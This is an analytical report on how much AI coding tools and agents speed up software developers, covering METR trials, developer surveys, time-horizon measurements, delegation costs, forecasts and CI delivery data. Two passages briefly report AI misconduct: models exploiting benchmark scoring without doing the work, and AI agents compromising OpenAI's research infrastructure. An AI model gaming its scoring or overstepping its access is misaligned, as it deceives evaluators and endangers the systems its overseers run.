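Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Waiting took only 4% of their time, so faster models alone wouldn't have removed the slowdown.

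Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge. Developers slowed down more on issues they knew better. That makes sense, because someone who already knows which line to change has little searching for AI to save. The 19% slowdown therefore can't be applied to a newcomer or to someone starting a small program.

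A common objection is that the participants hadn't learned to use the tools. Domenic Denicola, a participant who works on Google's Chrome browser, said company policy barred him from using most leading AI coding tools in his day job, so he had practised only on weekend projects. Only seven of the 16 participants (44%) had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with it, but seven people are too few to rule out a benefit from long practice.

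### What everyone expected, and what the developers believed

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to save them time. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to forecast the result, and offered them up to $50, or $100 in some cases, for accurate forecasts. The experts were further off than the developers. The table applies the average answers to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

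| Forecast, belief or result | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

After weeks of using the tools, the developers had barely changed their minds. They believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time, which was 39 percentage points away from the measured result.

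The developers knew how long their tasks took, since the result is based on times they reported themselves. They were also fairly good at predicting which issues would take longest. They misjudged how AI changed those times, a comparison they had to imagine because a developer fixes each bug only once, with AI or without it. Some participants found work with AI less tiring, and an hour that takes less effort may feel shorter, although Becker and colleagues found only mixed evidence that this contributed to the slowdown.

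The trial shows that experienced developers can sincerely believe AI sped them up when it slowed them down, which is a problem for any survey of time saved. The 39-point overestimate won't necessarily hold for all developers.

### The follow-up from February 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed completion times by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%).

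METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" means that tasks take 18% less time with AI, though it is easy to mistake for a slowdown. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take a returning developer 82 minutes with it and a new developer 96.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented the result as proof of an 18% boost to productivity. Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with AI having no effect in either group. METR considered the results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

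Some developers refused to take part in METR's study because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

Withholding tasks that AI speeds up can hide most of the benefit from a trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If she withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only the other six, and their total falls from 12 hours to 11, a saving of 8%.

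Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the hardest, leaving them out made work without AI look quicker than it was. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to put up with the rules.

Agents make time per task as hard to report as hours of AI use, especially when a developer runs several at once. A developer can use three agents to fix three bugs in an hour, when each bug would have taken her an hour by hand. If she records an hour for each, the trial shows no saving, although she did three hours' work in one. Several participants told METR that they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran and didn't know how much time to report.

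Most of these problems make AI's benefit look too small, and METR thought its estimates were probably a lower bound. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models speed developers up materially, but in the full account METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025.

An independent analysis of METR's published data gives some idea of how much the missing tasks matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. When TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing half resembled those with the largest gains, the overall estimate rose to 20%.

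TFD offered this as a rough exercise, not a best guess, and its generous assumptions may still be too low, because nobody submitted the most extreme tasks. If AI saves 6% on ten two-hour tasks and cuts an eleventh task from 20 hours to two, the total falls from 40 hours to about 21, a saving of 48%. Nearly all of that saving comes from the long task, which a developer would have withheld. METR thought only a minority of tasks and developers were missing, but a few long tasks are enough to change the average.

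By late 2025, AI was probably saving experienced open-source developers some time, but nobody knows how much. The 19% slowdown in the first trial is not a finding about current tools.

### Other evidence from 2026

Some developers still gained nothing measurable from agents. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports an industry study in which robotics developers worked on set tasks over two days. With the agent, they didn't complete more tasks, finish faster or produce better solutions. The exception was writing out a long table of robot movements, a task on which they did as well or better with the agent on both days. The researchers expect results to improve with training and experience, but two days is too short to test that.

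Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research and found 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it, of which a typical study used five. They concluded that AI assistants can support productivity but that the evidence doesn't allow a simple answer for all settings. The variety of measures is a reason for caution about pooled results. Li and colleagues, for example, cite an analysis of 29 studies that found a moderate positive effect of 0.33 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, an average developer with AI would do better than about 63% of those without it, but "better" could mean faster in one study and more lines of code in another.

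When its trials ran into problems, METR looked for cheaper methods. METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time each person spent gave an estimated time-savings factor of between 1.5 and 13, depending on the person.

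The staff member with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. This is consistent with parallel agents saving time, but a sample of seven people is too small to establish it.

METR called these factors a soft upper bound on the true productivity gain. The records leave out everything people did without Claude Code, and the language model's time estimates were usually longer than the staff's for the same work. The measure of time spent may also be too low, because it counted only ten-minute periods in which the person typed a message, so half an hour of reading might not have counted.

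People also use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. In a small check, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time that one staff member's tasks would have taken without AI. If an agent takes ten minutes to build a dashboard that would have taken a day, the time saving is large, but the dashboard may be worth very little. METR calls such projects "Cadillac tasks".

METR (2026) explained the difference using a hypothetical engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, she writes four documents and four pull requests a day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests. There are three ways to state her gain.

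| What to compare | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time for her old tasks, without and with AI | 8 hours ÷ 6 hours | 33% |
| Value of a day's work, with and without AI | √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) | 41% |
| Time for her new tasks, without and with AI | 12 hours ÷ 8 hours | 50% |

The middle row uses METR's assumption that the value of a day is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so she needs some of both. A different formula would change the middle figure, but under METR's simplifying assumptions it would stay between the other two. The three figures differ widely when AI speeds up one kind of work much more than the rest. If a pull request took five hours before AI and one hour after, the gains would be 67%, 124% and 200%.

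The research group Epoch AI applied METR's method of estimating effort to OpenAI's public repository for Codex. It found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor merged changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. But changes merged on one day may include work from earlier days, and the estimates again come from AI models.

METR's most recent work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if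 the estimate is right, Anthropic's developers don't necessarily finish their tasks in half the time, since better ideas also make models improve faster.

### What developers say they save

Self-reports usually show larger gains than trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, 87 of them software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked in several ways about the value of their work, respondents gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. Value would rise less than speed if people used AI partly for work that isn't worth much.

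METR doubted even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. Two of them had publicly visible results, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain.

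Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial was under way at that time, and experienced developers in it took 19% longer with AI. Both results could be right, because the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than time, but the developers in the trial had believed that AI was making them faster.

In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of respondents said that AI had increased their productivity, and 56.5% said they spent less time coding. Logs from developers' editors provide a weak check on some of these beliefs. They show that AI users increased their typing by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. But more typing doesn't mean finishing sooner, and the developers chose whether to use AI, so the difference may have other causes.

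The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Both figures come from surveys by Atlassian, which sells project management software, including AI tools.

The 68% figure was already hard to believe. Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) gives the full set of answers.

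| Hours saved per week, March 2025 | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 | 1% |
| 4–10 | 31% |
| 11–20 | 46% |
| 21–30 | 19% |
| More than 30 | 3% |

The last three rows add up to the 68%, so that figure counts only savings of more than ten hours. If we take the middle of each range, the average saving was about 15 hours. Developers working a 40-hour week would then be doing what had previously taken 55 hours. The same report cites an estimate that developers spend only 16% of their time writing code, or about six hours a week, so most of the saving would have to come from other work, and Atlassian did ask about the whole working week. But only 1% of its respondents reported saving less than four hours, while about a fifth of those in Stack Overflow's survey that year didn't use AI at all. Either Atlassian left out people who didn't use AI, or its respondents were unusual or greatly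 overestimated their savings.

In 2025 the research company Wakefield surveyed 3,500 people in six countries for Atlassian, half of them managers. Atlassian's 2026 survey covered just over 1,100 developers and about 400 leaders, and the new figure was 25%, according to the Swiss news report *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (Inside IT, 2026). The smaller share of managers can't explain the fall, because in 2025 managers gave almost the same answer about their teams (70%) as developers gave about themselves. The fall is also too large to be due to chance. A different way of finding respondents could explain part of it.

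It isn't clear whether the question changed too. Inside IT describes both figures as "at least ten hours", although the 2025 answer began at 11. If the 2026 survey did count people who saved exactly ten hours, that would have raised its figure rather than lowered it. Atlassian did change its question the year before. In 2024 it asked how much AI tools improved productivity, with answers from "not at all" to "extremely", and 62% chose "not at all" or "slightly". The apparent jump in 2025 therefore comes from comparing answers to two different questions. The 68% may be an outlier, and the actual rise and fall may have been less sharp.

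Some of the fall could still be real. In the 2026 survey, 87% of developers agreed that AI helped them write and ship code faster, but 65% reported extra work reviewing what it produced. A developer who uses the time she gains in writing code to review it can truthfully report that AI sped up her coding but saved her no time overall.

The two surveys from 2026 are also hard to reconcile with each other. Saving ten hours in a 40-hour week means working 1.25 times as fast, and only about a quarter of Atlassian's respondents reached that level. METR's median respondent claimed to work three times as fast, which would save 80 hours over a full week. METR's respondents also remembered their gains growing over the same year in which Atlassian's figure fell by 42 points.

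## Which tasks coding agents can finish without a person

The trials that measured time savings studied developers who could correct the AI as they worked. Judging forecasts that AI would do an engineer's job requires knowing how often an agent finishes a task alone and whether anybody would want to use the result. METR, which ran two of the time-savings trials, also publishes the time horizon, the best-known measure of what agents can do alone.

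### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon rates an AI model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR has since enlarged the set of tasks. To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 2.5.

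Each model then attempts every task six times, using software that lets it run commands and edit files. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring without doing the work. METR fits a curve to the results that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon describes how hard a task is. A model with a 27-hour horizon doesn't work for 27 hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour bug fixes don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a team could divide them up. METR's idea of a long task is work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another problem.

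*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, had given a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year.

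METR needed harder tasks because models were finishing nearly all the old ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its old tasks.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried different ways of handling the human timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those timings could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would put METR's 27 hours anywhere between 12 and 62. Among smaller corrections, accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's *Impact of modelling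 assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the timings might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%.

Multiplying the time a task takes a person by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take two. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early growth in horizons less impressive than it looks on a chart, but it doesn't affect the recent growth, which was all at longer lengths.

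### What a 50% success rate leaves out

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Tasks had to be about five and a half times shorter to raise its chance of success from 50% to 80%.

A model that averages 50% can also perform very differently from task to task. METR reports that among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest. Running it again would therefore have turned some of the failures into successes, but not most of them.

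METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. GPT-5's two published figures still allow a rough estimate. METR's curve implies the odds of success are (h ÷ t)^k, where h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and k sets how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, k is about 0.81. The last column below assumes the same k for a model with a 27-hour horizon.

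| Success rate | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| 97% | 2 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 6 minutes |

Apart from METR's figures for GPT-5 and the 27-hour figure, these numbers are extrapolations. METR suspects that noise makes its 80% horizons about a fifth too short, and Fithian's result makes any horizon between two and 30 minutes hard to estimate precisely. But even if the 97% horizon is wrong by a factor of five, a model that finishes 27-hour tasks half the time can finish tasks almost every time only if they take a couple of hours or less.

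### Passing the tests and pleasing the maintainer

METR's main tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The tasks in SWE-bench are much the same. This benchmark gives an agent a real issue from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on its solution. Li and colleagues cite a rise in scores on the benchmark's checked version from 2% in August 2024 to 78% in April 2026.

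Passing tests doesn't show that a project would want the code. Suppose an agent fixes the online shop's delivery bug by adding a special case for orders of exactly €50 and copying the pricing rule into a second file. Delivery is now free at €50, so the tests pass. A colleague would still send the code back, because the next person to change the price limit would have to find both copies.

In METR's study *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), project maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a code base, judged agents' solutions to SWE-bench issues. They rejected half of the solutions that had passed the tests, mainly for poor code quality and for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief news summary. If that rate held for an agent that passes the tests on 78% of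 issues, maintainers would accept its work on 39%. This figure is only an illustration, since newer agents may write tidier code.

Maintainers also reject working code from people. If they rejected 20% of human solutions under the same conditions, the gap between agents and people would be 30 percentage points rather than 50. It is also easier to teach agents a project's conventions than to improve their ability, since the project can put its conventions in an instruction file.

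The share of agents' pull requests that projects merge is hard to interpret. Developers may give agents the easier jobs, which raises the rate. They may also start three attempts at the same job and keep one, which lowers the rate to a third even if all three work. Some repositories don't require approval, so developers can merge code that nobody has reviewed.

Li and colleagues studied two AI projects, vLLM and SGLang, and found that only 32 of about 33,000 merged pull requests came from bot accounts, including seven from Copilot. They conclude that people drove nearly all of the growth in the projects' output. But account names are weak evidence of who wrote the code, because a developer who has Claude Code write a change usually submits it under her own name. The same paper suggests elsewhere that AI may have produced a substantial share of the output. The figures do show that people submitted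 almost all of the merged changes under their own names.

The paper's "monthly merge rate" divides the pull requests merged in a month by those opened in that month, so it isn't an acceptance rate either. A team that opens 100 and merges 110 by clearing an old backlog scores 110%. A hidden mistake can do the most damage in security-related work. Li and colleagues cite research showing that projects merge agents' security-related pull requests less often than agents' other pull requests and take longer to decide on them.

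Agents often fail because they lack knowledge that the team has never written down. Robbes and colleagues describe an observational study of 19 developers using Cursor in which this was the main obstacle. Some of the developers handed over whole tasks, while others split the work into steps. METR's tasks mostly avoid this problem by design. Its two-hour tasks are comparable to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project might need much less time.

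### Results on real work

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of agents' success inside a company. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

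Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. If agents had succeeded on, for example, 60% of all tasks of that length, they would have finished fewer than 30% without help.

OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, double the earlier 23%. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. Agents with these success rates are useful for checking training runs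 but would be a poor replacement for an engineer who writes complex inference code.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. At 80% success, his figures imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's real tasks and nine for Google's. He compares these with a projected 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI figure. That projection is also for 80% success and comes from converting scores on another index into time horizons, whereas METR's similar figure of 27 hours is a measurement at 50% success. When Naam uses the same models for both sides of the comparison, the gap shrinks to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

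Even 33 times is a very large gap, though some of it may come from tasks that no agent could have completed. If 15% of a company's requests are impossible or too vague to satisfy, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, that alone makes the horizon five and a half times shorter. If 20% are impossible, the agent must complete all the others. Real work includes vague and impossible requests, though, so a buyer who wants to know what an agent will finish should give Naam's figures more weight than METR's.

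Other tests from 2026 support the broad point that agents do best where a computer can check the answer:

- METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success.
- METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
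- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Epoch is a research group, so this is only indirect evidence about software.

### When it pays to hand over a task

An agent doesn't have to be reliable to be worth using. In this invented example, a developer can do a task herself in four hours. Briefing an agent takes her half an hour, and reviewing its work takes an hour. If the agent fails, she does the task herself after all. With a success rate of p, she spends on average

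0.5 + 1 + 4 × (1 − p) hours.

This is less than four hours whenever p is above 37.5%, so an agent can save her time even if it fails more often than it succeeds.

If she skips the review and a missed error takes 40 hours to fix, including redoing the task, her average time becomes 0.5 + 40 × (1 − p) hours. Assuming her review would have caught every error, skipping it saves time only when 36 × (1 − p) is less than one hour, which means a success rate above about 97%. At 80%, she would average 2.3 hours with review and 8.5 without it, which is more than twice as long as doing the task by hand.

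When an agent's success rate is between 37.5% and 97%, it makes sense to use it and check everything it does. That range is wide enough to explain why about nine in ten developers use AI but most won't let an agent run unattended. The range also changes with the costs.

| Change to the example | Delegating with review pays above | Skipping review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 97.2% |
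| Review takes 15 minutes | 19% | 99.3% |
| Review takes two hours | 62.5% | 94.4% |
| An escaped error costs 8 hours | 37.5% | 75% |
| An escaped error costs 400 hours | 37.5% | 99.7% |
| Review misses one error in five | 78% | 96.5% |
| The agent's computing costs as much as an hour of her time | 62.5% | 97.2% |

Imperfect review affects the lower limit most, because delegation now carries some risk of the 40-hour repair. Faster review widens the range at both ends. If reviewing the agent's code took three and a half hours, delegating with review could never save time, and the developer would have to choose between doing the task herself and using the agent's code without review.

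Computing is expensive for the heaviest users of coding agents. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day. Errors that no one catches can also lead to losses far greater than 40 hours of work. Help Net Security reports that on 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training models after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

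A developer can do better than these averages if she can predict which tasks the agent will fail. For example, she might have three four-hour tasks, one on which the agent always succeeds, one on which it always fails and one on which it succeeds half the time. Doing all three by hand takes 12 hours, and giving them all to the agent takes an average of 10.5. If she recognises the task the agent always fails and does it herself from the start, the average falls to nine hours. Two developers with the same agent can therefore get quite different results.

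On the success curve used earlier, GPT-5 would have completed about 39% of four-hour tasks, barely enough to make delegation worthwhile for the developer in this example. A model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 83%, saving her nearly half her time, but she should still review everything. A model would need a 50% horizon of about 285 hours to reach 97%, which would take about another year if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months. These estimates apply to tidy tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's 46% on shorter real tasks suggests that models would take longer to reach 97% on ordinary work.

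### Releasing work that nobody has read

Autonomous delivery, the highest level of adoption, is much harder to document than delegation. Robbes and colleagues describe practice ranging from "vibe coding", with little or no supervision, to serious development with much more oversight. A developer who vibe codes a private script and runs it unread has technically released unreviewed software, but nobody else may ever use it. Repository data can't identify unreviewed releases either, because it records who merged a change but not whether that person read it.

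OpenAI is a natural place to look for agents that finish tasks without a person, because it makes its own agents and its staff use them all day. People there still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model, but this doesn't prove that someone reads every line of the underlying code, since a company can control its releases while checking small changes only with automated tests. A convincing case would need a record of the requests, the rules under which the agent could release its work, and the failures that followed. Such cases are most likely in internal tools and throwaway scripts, where errors do little harm and the 75% row of the table is a better guide than the 97% row.

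### How the forecasts of work without a developer fared

The table scores each forecast twice, once on the reading most favourable to the forecaster and once on the strictest. It also includes two forecasts from this section, OpenAI's forecast of an AI research intern and Ajeya Cotra's prediction of METR's time horizon.

| Forecast | Most favourable reading | Strictest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg: a mid-level AI engineer in 2025 | Unproven, since a private prototype would count | Wrong |
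| OpenAI: an automated research intern by September 2026 | Right | Wrong |
| Cotra: a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | Close | Close, if the new tasks are comparable |
| Musk: AI writes machine code directly by the end of 2026 | Open for a few more weeks | Almost certainly wrong |
| *AI 2027*: better than every living coder in March 2027 | Possible on checkable tasks | Very unlikely |
| Amodei: all software engineering by January 2027 ("may") | No credit | Almost certainly won't happen |
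| Amodei: anything on a computer by 2027 to 2029 | Open | Open |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Open | Open |
| Marcus: no reliable bug-free large programs in 2029 | Open | Open |
| Redwood Research: even odds of full automation by 2032 | Open | Open |
| SAP: no human developers "within a few years" ("may") | No credit | Open |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: no replacement by AI | Right so far | Impossible to confirm |

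Mark Zuckerberg's forecast was wrong if it meant that AI would do a mid-level engineer's work to a company's standard. At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, meaning that the model succeeded at about half of the tasks that take a person that long. An engineer who failed at half of her five-hour tasks, even with clear instructions and no colleagues to deal with, would not be doing the job. Outsiders can't rule out that a better prototype existed in 2025, but OpenAI's results from late 2026 make that hard to believe.

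OpenAI both set the goal for its research intern and judged the result. It defined the intern only as a system that "can" carry out well-defined tasks under direction, and the agents do that. If an intern must finish most half-day assignments without help, the agents fall short, with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours.

Dario Amodei's most recent forecast, that AI might do every software engineering task by January, is nearly due. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from Amodei's own company, a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Automating that work is harder than automating ordinary software engineering, but METR's assessment and the results from Epoch and OpenAI together make it unlikely that AI will do every engineering task by January. Because Amodei said only that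 this might happen, the outcome shouldn't count for or against him. His longer-term forecast, in which he stated 70% to 80% confidence, should be scored when it comes due in 2029.

*AI 2027*'s forecast is more plausible if it covers only coding. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. But those people aren't the best coders alive, and the scenario predicted faster gains in reliability than occurred. A commenter on tdo's post read its chart as showing an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes that August. The forecast has almost no chance on the wider Manifold version, which includes designing and monitoring systems.

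Elon Musk's forecast about AI producing machine code has no threshold, so a single demonstration might satisfy it. But it is wrong as a description of how software gets made, since developers still have agents write in Python, Java and other ordinary languages.

Cotra's forecast was useful because it gave a number and a range. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the time horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40. By March, after Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast was much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours. Even if the horizon keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach only about 35 hours by the end of December, so her January forecast looks more accurate than her March view.

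None of the sceptics' forecasts has failed yet, partly because they have distant deadlines or no deadline at all. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that deciding what to build and delivering it would hold back automation, which fits the division of labour at OpenAI. But people may keep those decisions because of company policy as well as the limits of the models.

Gary Marcus's forecast is at greater risk of being wrong. A developer who finishes 100 lines a day needs about 800 hours to write a program of 10,000 lines. If the current rate of doubling continues, models would succeed half the time on tasks of that length around May 2028, before his date. On the curve used above, they wouldn't reach a 97% success rate until about March 2030, after his date, so the outcome may depend on what "reliably" means in his forecast. Small changes in the trend would move either date by many months, and Marcus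 also required the code to be free of bugs and the instructions to come from a non-expert.

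## What happens to the extra code in review, testing and release

Most agents still fail too often for teams to release their code without reviewing it, so every change they write adds to what a team has to review, test and release. Suppose the online shop's developers write 50 changes a week, and their colleagues review and merge them all. With AI, the developers write 100 changes a week, but the reviewers can handle only 20% more than before. The team therefore finishes 60 changes a week, and the other 40 wait for review.

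| Weeks after writing doubles | Merged that week | Waiting | Wait for a new change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 0.7 weeks |
| 4 | 60 | 160 | 2.7 weeks |
| 12 | 60 | 480 | 8 weeks |

If the reviewers take changes in the order they arrive, a customer who complains in week 12 about a delivery charge waits two months for a fix that an agent may have written in ten minutes. Each developer can still truthfully report that AI doubled the number of changes she writes.

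No team would let the queue grow for long. Developers might start fewer tasks or abandon old ones. Reviewers might skim, which shortens the queue but lets more faults reach customers. Hiring more reviewers helps only until testing or release reaches its limit. If reviewers could pass all 100 changes but the shop could test and release only 80, the other 20 would remain unfinished.

Once a queue stops growing, the average time a change spends in the system equals the number of unfinished changes divided by the number finished per week. Confident Commit (2026) explains this rule, which the operations researcher John Little published in 1961, in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*. If the shop finishes 60 changes a week and starts no new work while 120 are unfinished, a change takes 120 ÷ 60 = 2 weeks on average. A limit of 60 would cut that to one week, and the shop would still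 finish 60 changes a week as long as the reviewers never ran out of work.

### CircleCI's record of tests and releases

CircleCI, which publishes *Confident Commit*, sells continuous integration (CI) systems. These automatically build and test code when a developer submits it, and can also release it. CircleCI calls each sequence of these steps a workflow and measures throughput by the number of workflow runs per day. Runs on feature branches test changes still in progress, and runs on the main branch normally test newly merged code.

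CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) covers more than 28 million runs from September 2025. Average throughput had risen 59% in a year, but the median had risen only 4%. A few very active customers can produce a gap like that. If nine teams each keep running ten workflows a day and a tenth goes from 100 to 212, the average rises 59% and the median stays the same. CircleCI's busiest customer ran about 136,000 workflows a day, roughly ten times as many as the previous year's leader.

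| Change in daily runs over a year | All branches | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | +4% | +15% | −7% |
| Top 10% | +47% | +49% | +1% |
| Top 5% | +97% | +85% | +26% |

CircleCI concluded that fewer than one team in 20 could absorb the extra code without slowing down. The table doesn't quite support that. In the last row, runs on all branches grew faster than runs on either kind of branch, which can't happen within a fixed group of teams. CircleCI probably ranked its customers separately for each column and each year. The figures do show that the gap between the busiest users and the typical one widened, but no row would capture the large gain made by a team that moved from the middle into the top tenth.

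Bowley argues in *More code, less delivery* that throughput should measure work all the way to the main branch, so feature-branch runs don't count. He is right that unmerged code delivers nothing. But even main-branch runs are an imperfect count of finished changes, because some of them start on a timer or after a release. According to CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026), submitted code triggers nearly all of the median team's runs but only 83% of runs by the top 5% of teams. Some of the top teams' growth could therefore be extra testing of the same code.

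Feature-branch runs test work that may still ship, so it is a mistake to count them all as waste. Thoughtworks wrote in *The delivery gap is the strategy gap* that the overwhelming majority of the activity CircleCI measured "never reaches production". But the median is 3.9 feature-branch runs for each run on the main branch, so about four-fifths of all runs would test unfinished work even if every change eventually shipped.

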